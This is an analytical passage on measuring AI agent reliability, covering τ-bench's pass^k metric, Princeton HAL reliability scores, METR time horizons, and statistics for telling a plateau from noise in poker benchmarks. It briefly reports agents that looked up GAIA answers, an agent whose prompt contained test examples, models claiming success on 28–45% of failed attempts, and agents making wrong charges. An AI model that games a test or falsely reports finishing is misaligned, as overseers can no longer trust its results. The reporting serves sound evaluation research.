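The newer models may be better at running a shop, but the shop's recovery doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to them. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions together and kept adjusting them, without a clear division between the phases. Employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even with the old model and software. People also continued to rescue the agents from awkward situations. Separating the model's effect from the scaffold's would require a comparison that changes only one of them at a time.

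A trial in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom suggests that the customers affected how well the agent did. Futurism reports that an agent with a manager and $1,000 in starting funds bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The journalists had been invited to look for weaknesses, so this was a harsher test than an ordinary office.

There are very few real shops to learn from. Project Vend is essentially one continuous run, because its four machines belonged to the same business and changed along with it. The newsroom trial adds a second group of customers. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had installed seven machines by that month, all at AI companies or firms close to the industry. Their sales totaled just over $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine, and they differed in location, customers and the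 agents that ran them. No model has had close to five comparable years in a real shop.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models invent businesses and compete for real profits. One of the businesses it lists, a service for same-day funeral programmes, had made two sales and was down $503. Another, a Christmas business, had made four sales and was down $177. New businesses often lose money at first, so these figures are weak evidence of how the models would do over a year, but they are so far unlike the steady profits in the simulation.

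## Repeating a task with variable users and faulty tools

In 2024, a simulated customer-service conversation cost about 60 cents, so researchers could afford to give a model the same task many times.

### Two agents that both average 90%

Suppose two agents each handle ten kinds of refund request, and both succeed 90% of the time. One has a 10% chance of failing on any request. The other always handles nine kinds correctly and always gets the tenth wrong. A company could send the tenth kind to a human and leave the rest to the second agent. It can't do this with the first agent, because any request might go wrong.

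In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure, pass^k, that distinguishes such agents. It is the chance that all *k* independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. For the erratic agent, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| Steady | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Programming tests often report pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. By that measure the erratic agent looks better, with a pass@8 of almost 100%. Pass@k makes sense for code, where software can run every attempt and keep one that works, but a customer who has received the wrong refund can't choose the result of another attempt.

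To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and average this fraction over all tasks:

(number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes) ÷ (number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts)

If an agent solves a task in four of five attempts, six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.64. That method overestimates pass^2 on average because random variation in the observed rate inflates its square.

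### A customer, a rulebook and a database

τ-bench (the first letter is a Greek tau) has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent receives the company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing the customer database, which it cannot see in any other way. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent doesn't see.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves more, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both amounts, and file the return. The attempt counts as a success only if the final database is exactly right and the agent's messages contain both numbers.

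The database always responds to the same command in the same way, and the researchers set the agent's temperature to 0. Most of the variation between attempts must therefore have started with the customer's wording, which they sampled at a temperature of 1.

GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, solved 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. This was between the scores of an erratic agent with a 61% chance on every task (2%) and a steady agent that always solved the same 61% of tasks (61%).

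Yao and colleagues examined 36 of the model's failures in the shop. In just over half, it gave the customer wrong information or entered a wrong detail, such as the wrong lamp for an exchange. In a quarter it chose the wrong kind of action, and in most of the others it completed only part of the request. Removing the rules from the prompt cut its airline score from 33% to 11%, but its shop score only from 61% to 57%. Its successes in the shop evidently depended more on common sense than on the rules.

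Later versions are more demanding. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers have their own tools, so the agent sometimes has to talk a customer through a step that it can't take itself. Agents performed significantly worse than in a version where they controlled everything. According to systems-analysis.ru, the maintainers released τ³-bench in March 2026, which corrected tasks and added voice conversations and a bank. Other tests have also adopted the stricter scoring, including CAR-bench, a 2026 competition that ranks entrants by pass^3.

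### Newer scores and broken tasks

Newer models do better on the original airline tasks, though the improvement is less clear than one might expect. *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, from Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), reports a score of 51.6% for that model. GPT-4o scored 35.2% in a somewhat different set-up. The highest score for these tasks in HAL's *Benchmark* table is 58.8%.

Part of the shortfall comes from flaws in the test. According to the same page, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory rules, so an agent can do everything right and still fail. On the other 26 tasks, the top accuracy in Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* is 83.1%. Princeton also withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's prompt included examples from the test, according to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*.

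Toloka, a company that sells AI training data and evaluations, used τ-bench's software to build a set of factory tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 60% of them at least once in five attempts, but only 6% all five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest success rate on single attempts, at 44%. Both models date from 2025, and Toloka published the scores without confidence intervals.

### Twelve measures of reliability

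*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study so far. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 sound airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching the web and working with files. Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, self-assessment and the harm caused by mistakes.

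Consistency of outcomes is the measure closest to pass^k. If an agent solves a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the attempts all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. The steady agent from the earlier example would score 1, and the erratic agent 0.64. But an agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, because the researchers designed the measure not to rise automatically with accuracy.

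They measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy, capping the result at 1. The alterations include tool failures, changed data formats and rephrased requests. To measure self-assessment, they ask the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

The table compares an early and a later model on the airline tasks, using Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku* and Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2*.

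| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (early 2024) | GPT-5.2 (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.761 | 0.795 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Robustness to rephrased requests | 1.000 | 0.872 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 |
| Share of attempts without a rule violation | 0.359 | 0.949 |

Accuracy tripled while the consistency score barely moved. However, a large change does not show up in that score, so the result is weaker support than it seems for the study's main conclusion that reliability has improved only a little.

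The study's protocol specifies five attempts per task, but these two models' scores fit three attempts per task, or 78 per model. This implies that Haiku had mixed results on seven of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.2 on six, which explains the similar scores. Haiku solved at most three tasks on all three attempts, while GPT-5.2 solved 12 or 13. Their pass^2 scores are therefore 12% and 53%. If a model solved a task once, the chance that another attempt at it would also succeed was 56% for Haiku and 87% for GPT-5.2.

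Haiku mostly failed consistently, and few users would call that reliable. One pair of models on 26 tasks doesn't establish a trend, but it shows how much the answer depends on whether repeated failure counts toward the score.

### Failures that repeat and failures that don't

In a second analysis by Toloka, a new model version or a higher reasoning setting mostly fixed tasks that the model had sometimes passed before. Tasks that it had always failed stayed unsolved 93–99% of the time. In about 74% of cases where a GPT or Claude model sometimes passed a task, it made the same mistake in the same field every time it failed, so chance mainly determined whether the model caught the mistake, not which mistake it made.

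This is the company's own analysis, and it doesn't necessarily conflict with the Princeton scores. Haiku failed 16 to 18 of the airline tasks on every attempt, while GPT-5.2 failed only seven or eight that consistently, so persistent failures do disappear over nearly two years of releases, even if each upgrade removes few of them.

### What the robustness scores cover

Most models score close to 1 for robustness to tool faults, but the test exposes them to few faults. The software triggers a fault in 20% of tool calls. In the published code, it then retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so the agent sees an error in only about 2% of its calls. The agents in the block-stacking task by Deng and colleagues had a much harder job, since every action failed 20% of the time.

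Rephrased requests cause more trouble. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways. A customer who asked for a one-way economy flight after 11 AM might instead say that they're "not a morning person" and don't need anything fancy. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about an eighth. Some of that drop may be noise, because luck can lower a score but can't raise it above the cap of 1. Haiku's perfect score also means little, because it rarely succeeded even with the original wording.

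Several models had larger drops on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas a web search that starts in the wrong direction can keep getting further off track.

### Agents that don't know when they have failed

Inconsistency would matter less if agents could flag the cases they were unsure about for a human to check. GPT-5.2's calibration of 0.728 means its stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by an average of 27 percentage points. Every model was overconfident on the airline tasks, although the newer Claude models were somewhat less so.

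Discrimination is the chance that an agent gives a randomly chosen success a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5, so GPT-5.2's score of 0.567 is almost useless for choosing which cases to check. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could improve their accuracy on the airline tasks even modestly by skipping those they were unsure of. On GAIA, recent models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones did, but they are no better at telling which of their answers are wrong. Toloka found a similar problem in its own runs: models other than GPT reported that they were done in 28–45% of their failed attempts.

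Rule-following has improved much more. In GPT-4o's grading of the transcripts, Haiku broke a rule in almost two-thirds of its airline attempts and GPT-5.2 in about one in twenty. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation across all models.

### Did reliability rise as fast as accuracy?

Across the 15 agents in Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, average accuracy on GAIA and the airline tasks ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. On the airline tasks, they made small gains in reliability.

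However, there was less room for improvement in the overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and self-assessment. The oldest models already scored high on robustness, and they earned points for consistency when they failed a task repeatedly. The figures have also changed since the February 2026 preprint. Its formula scored any task with mixed results as zero, which made agents look less consistent than they were. The researchers have since corrected this and blocked several ways for agents to look up GAIA's answers.

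In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. They also think that agents acting alone in high-stakes work need an accuracy of at least 99.9% before the pattern of their failures stops mattering, and no agent on the tracker is close to that.

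### METR's 50% and 80% horizons

METR instead measures dependability by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating a model's success rate to how long the tasks take those people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon on METR's original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure was a record, but the 80% figure was about the same as for older models. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% thus shortened the horizon by a factor of about eleven. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but that is too far from the data to be reliable.

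METR's curve pools different tasks of similar length, so the gap between the horizons isn't quite the gap that pass^k measures. A model with 80% success at 27 minutes might solve each 27-minute task four times in five, or it might always solve four-fifths of them and never solve the rest.

Newer estimates are higher. METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the new suite was about 5 hours 20 minutes before a correction in March that lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. The 80% horizon is also rising, and the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*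 that it doubles about every four months.

METR (2026) cautions that its method has wide error bars, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Horizons also vary greatly with the kind of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

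## How to tell a plateau from a ceiling or a noisy test

A new model may score no higher than the last one because the skill has stopped improving (a plateau), because the test has no room left to show improvement (a ceiling), or because the improvement is smaller than the test's random error (a noisy test). These are easy to confuse. The Metaculus bots, for example, made no visible progress against professional forecasters for four tournaments, then closed most of the gap.

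### What a sound test needs

A difference between two generations is evidence of progress only if nothing but the model has changed. Each generation should face the same tasks, or new ones made by the same recipe, with the same prompt, the same scaffold and a comparable computing budget. A sound test also needs:

- a way to remove luck or average it out, as AIVAT does in poker;
- fresh instances, so that newer models can't have trained on the answers;
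- an absolute reference such as equilibrium play, because a rating relative to other models can stay flat while all of them improve;
- room above the best current score;
- a threshold, stated in advance, for what will count as a plateau.

The opponent that models are tested against also has to stay the same. GTO Wizard keeps improving its poker program, so a model that loses the same amount to it next year may have got better. Keeping an old version of the program available would solve this.

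Sorting results by difficulty can reveal a ceiling. In Shadarevian and colleagues' generated card games, the gap between the best and worst ratings grew with temporal contingency, from 1.8 chips in the lowest third of games to 3.0 in the middle third and 5.0 in the highest. Someone who tested models on only the easy games might conclude that progress had stopped.

A test's ceiling can be well below 100%. Nearly half of τ-bench's original airline tasks have known faults. In forecasting, nobody knows how much of the remaining error is due to chance.

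### Is the gap larger than the noise?

GPT-5.3 lost 16.0 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI in the benchmark by Provost and colleagues. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 in a later run by Li and colleagues. The standard errors are 3.0 and 2.5, which gives the difference a standard error of

√(3.0² + 2.5²) = 3.9

The gap of 2.8 is 0.7 standard errors. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from −4.9 to +10.5, so GPT-5.5 may be somewhat worse than GPT-5.3, or it may have cut the remaining loss by well over half. Even if the ± for GPT-5.5 is really a 95% interval, the gap is only 0.9 standard errors.

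Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of hands. For a gap of 2.8 to equal two standard errors, the standard error of the difference must fall to 1.4. Starting from 5,000 hands, that takes

5,000 × (3.9 ÷ 1.4)² ≈ 39,000 hands per model

If both models had a standard error of 3, the number of hands needed would be about 46,000. Even then, if the true gap is 2.8, the measured gap will exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires a standard error of 1.0 for the gap, which takes about 76,000 hands per model. GPT-5.3 cost 21 cents a hand and GPT-5.5 roughly 30 cents, so the two runs would cost about $39,000.

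Published standard errors may also be too small. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation software understates them by 40 to 60%, so the true values are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. *evalci* (2026) warns that a two-point gap on a test of a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

### Getting more from the same number of runs

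Repeating a task reduces only some of the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the luck of which tasks are in the test from the randomness of the model's answers. With *n* tasks and *K* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ K) ÷ n

Suppose the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the average variance within a task is 1/6. With the 26 sound airline tasks, the standard error would be 9.8 percentage points with one attempt per task and 7.3 with three. Even with unlimited attempts, it would be 5.7, because 26 tasks are a small sample of what an airline agent has to do.

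Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples to 1/4. A single attempt at each question is as noisy as before, and averaging over more attempts no longer reduces the noise.

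Giving both models the same tasks is more effective, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If their scores have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

A correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results would halve the 39,000 hands needed. Pairing would probably help less in poker, because AIVAT already removes much of the luck that two models would share if they played the same deals.

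An experimenter can also check the method by giving a model the same prompt more than once. When Shadarevian and colleagues replayed matches with corrected rulebooks, 84 to 94% of decisions stayed the same. But the same models repeated their own answers to an identical prompt only 88 to 97% of the time, so the changed decisions may not be due to the corrections.

### A straight line or a constant halving time

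Even a precise score has to be compared with a prediction. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Epoch AI dates GPT-5.3 Codex to 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.5 to 23 April. If we use the Codex date for GPT-5.3, the loss fell from 136.2 bb/100 for GPT-4 to 16.0 for GPT-5.3 in just under 35 months.

That is an average improvement of 3.5 bb/100 a month. If the loss kept falling by that amount for another two and a half months, GPT-5.5 would lose about 7 bb/100. The same improvement is a fall by a factor of 8.5, which is about 3.1 halvings, or one every 11 months. If the loss instead kept halving at that rate, GPT-5.5 would lose about 14 bb/100.

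| Date | Straight line (bb/100) | Halving every 11 months (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (GPT-4) | −136 | −136 |
| February 2026 (GPT-5.3) | −16 | −16 |
| April 2026 (GPT-5.5, measured at −13.2) | −7 | −14 |
| End of 2026 | +21 | −8 |

GPT-5.5 falls short of the straight-line trend, which suggests that progress is slowing, but it matches the trend expected if losses halve at a constant rate.

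The last row is a good reason to prefer the halving time. GTO Wizard AI plays close to equilibrium, so the best possible result against it is little better than breaking even, far below +21. Results must therefore soon fall below the straight line, even if models keep improving. A constant halving time fits this limit because each period removes the same share of the remaining loss.

Still, two points cannot establish either pattern, because a line and a halving curve each have two adjustable numbers and can pass through any two losses exactly. GPT-5.5 is only 1.4 standard errors from the straight line after allowing for the noise in all three scores, which isn't enough to rule out even the line.

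GPT-4o could serve as a third point, but the results don't show which version played. If it was the original from May 2024, the curve predicts a loss of 57 and the line predicts 88, so the measured loss of 60.9 (standard error 7.6) clearly fits the curve better. If it was the November 2024 version, the predictions are 39 and 66, and the same loss fits the line better.

Starting a trend from a record score also tends to make the next model look disappointing, because the best of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting had the best score in the original benchmark. If GPT-5.3 at its two settings and GPT-5.4 were all equally good, the best of their three scores would be too high by about 3 bb/100 on average, which is roughly the whole gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5.

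### Other changes that look like progress or failure

A better scaffold can raise a score even when the model itself hasn't improved. GPT-5.5 lost only 5.7 bb/100 with PokerSkill's expert rules, so a plot of each model's best published score would put it slightly ahead of the straight line and show no slowdown. But testing only with one minimal scaffold can hide what a model can do, as Astra's results with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses showed. A good solution is to test every generation with both a fixed scaffold and the best one available, and to report the two series separately.

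More thinking has a similar effect. GPT-5.4 shows either no measurable progress over GPT-4o or a 71% reduction in losses, depending on how much it is allowed to think.

An "equal budget" could mean equal reasoning or equal spending. At equal spending, models have clearly improved since GPT-4. Playing 5,000 hands cost $403 with GPT-4, $323 with Claude Opus 4.6, and $72 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet Opus lost 85% less than GPT-4 and Gemini lost 77% less. Price is an imperfect measure of computing, but higher spending cannot fully explain the improvement.

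Training on a test's domain can also raise the score without any broader gain. Dai and colleagues roughly halved a small model's losses to a solver in Leduc hold'em by training it on solver play. If a developer did the same for a frontier model in full poker, the result could look like a year of general progress. One way to check is to see whether the improvement shrinks as the games become less like poker. Shadarevian and colleagues ran a version of this check and found no such pattern, but they compared models' leads over other models rather than one company's gains over time.

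Some reports of failure rest on small or old models. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) tested models from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. They conclude that language models alone "fundamentally cannot solve" it. But the prompt demanded a one-word answer with no explanation and described only the squares up to two steps away in each direction. The researchers also used the version without slippery ice, so the test didn't measure how models handle chance.

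Their second experiment shows why small models are a poor guide to larger ones. A language model could override a conventional navigation program on maps smaller than those the program had trained on. On the smallest maps, the program never reached the goal, either alone or with language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. It succeeded 7% of the time with a 14-billion-parameter model and 95% of the time with a 32-billion-parameter model. A researcher who had stopped at 14 billion could easily have reported that larger models don't help.

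### Does the skill merely follow general capability?

Newer models may play better poker simply because they are better at most things. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Among twelve models with both an index score and a poker result using the default prompt, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.93.

Models with similar index scores can differ at poker. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 155.1 on the index and GPT-5.3 Codex scores 155.9, but Gemini lost 31 big blinds per 100 hands while GPT-5.3 lost 16, a gap of 3.9 standard errors. Effort could explain the gap, since GPT-5.3's run cost 14 times as much.

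A partial correlation estimates whether two scores still go together among models of equal general capability. For scores *x* and *y*, with general capability *z* held fixed, it is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) ÷ √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

For the ten models that played the six games of other kinds, rank on those games and rank on the 50 generated card games each have a correlation of 0.72 with rank on LMArena. If general capability, as LMArena measures it, were all that the two game ranks had in common, the correlation between them would be about 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52. It is 0.95, so the partial correlation, controlling for LMArena rank, is (0.95 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.90.

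Shadarevian and colleagues ran this six-game check after the fact. The test they planned before looking up any LMArena scores used three of the games and gave 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.00. This is good evidence that the games share a skill that LMArena doesn't capture. But LMArena is an imperfect measure of general capability, so some of that capability remains in the partial correlation. The Epoch index would probably be a stricter control.

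A correlation across models also doesn't show whether the skill is still rising. Researchers would have to compare gains on the two kinds of test over time to find out. The Epoch index rose by less than three points from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.5, and the intervals overlap heavily, so a clear jump in poker would have been surprising.

### What would count as an answer

Showing a plateau requires a test precise enough to rule out any improvement large enough to matter, so failing to find a significant improvement does not establish one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles a similar problem by fixing in advance the range within which a difference counts as negligible (the equivalence bounds).

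The following thresholds are proposals that no organisation has adopted. They apply to the share of the remaining error that a year of development removes. A reduction of at least 30% would count as continued improvement if its 95% interval excludes zero. A result would count as a plateau if the whole interval lies below a 20% reduction. Any other result would leave the question open.

| Test | Remaining error | Latest suitable figure | Proposed sign of a continued rise after a year | Proposed sign of a plateau after a year |
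|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads-up poker | Loss to a fixed version of GTO Wizard AI | 13.2 bb/100 (GPT-5.5) | 9.2 or less | Test rules out a loss below 10.6 |
| Repeated airline tasks | Chance that another attempt fails after one success | 13% (GPT-5.2) | 9% or less | Test rules out a rate below 10.4% |
| Bandit problems | Regret beyond that of UCB | None for successive frontier models | 30% lower | Test rules out a 20% reduction |

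The airline row would need far more than 26 tasks. The bandit row needs a first measurement before anyone can look for a trend. Forecasting is harder to include because the lowest achievable error is unknown. But if averaging the bots' and professionals' forecasts reliably beats both teams, neither team has reached that lowest error.

A plateau in one test could be peculiar to that test, so a general claim should rest on the same result in at least two tests with different main sources of uncertainty, over two consecutive years. If the Epoch index kept rising during that time, the plateau would be specific to these skills. If the index stalled too, the cause would probably be broader.

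Confirming a plateau takes many more poker hands than confirming an improvement. If poker losses keep halving every 11 months, a model released a year after GPT-5.5 will lose about 6.3 big blinds per 100 hands. With noise like GPT-5.5's, about 10,000 hands per model would give an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. If the newer model is no better, it would take about 70,000 hands per model to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% reduction in losses.
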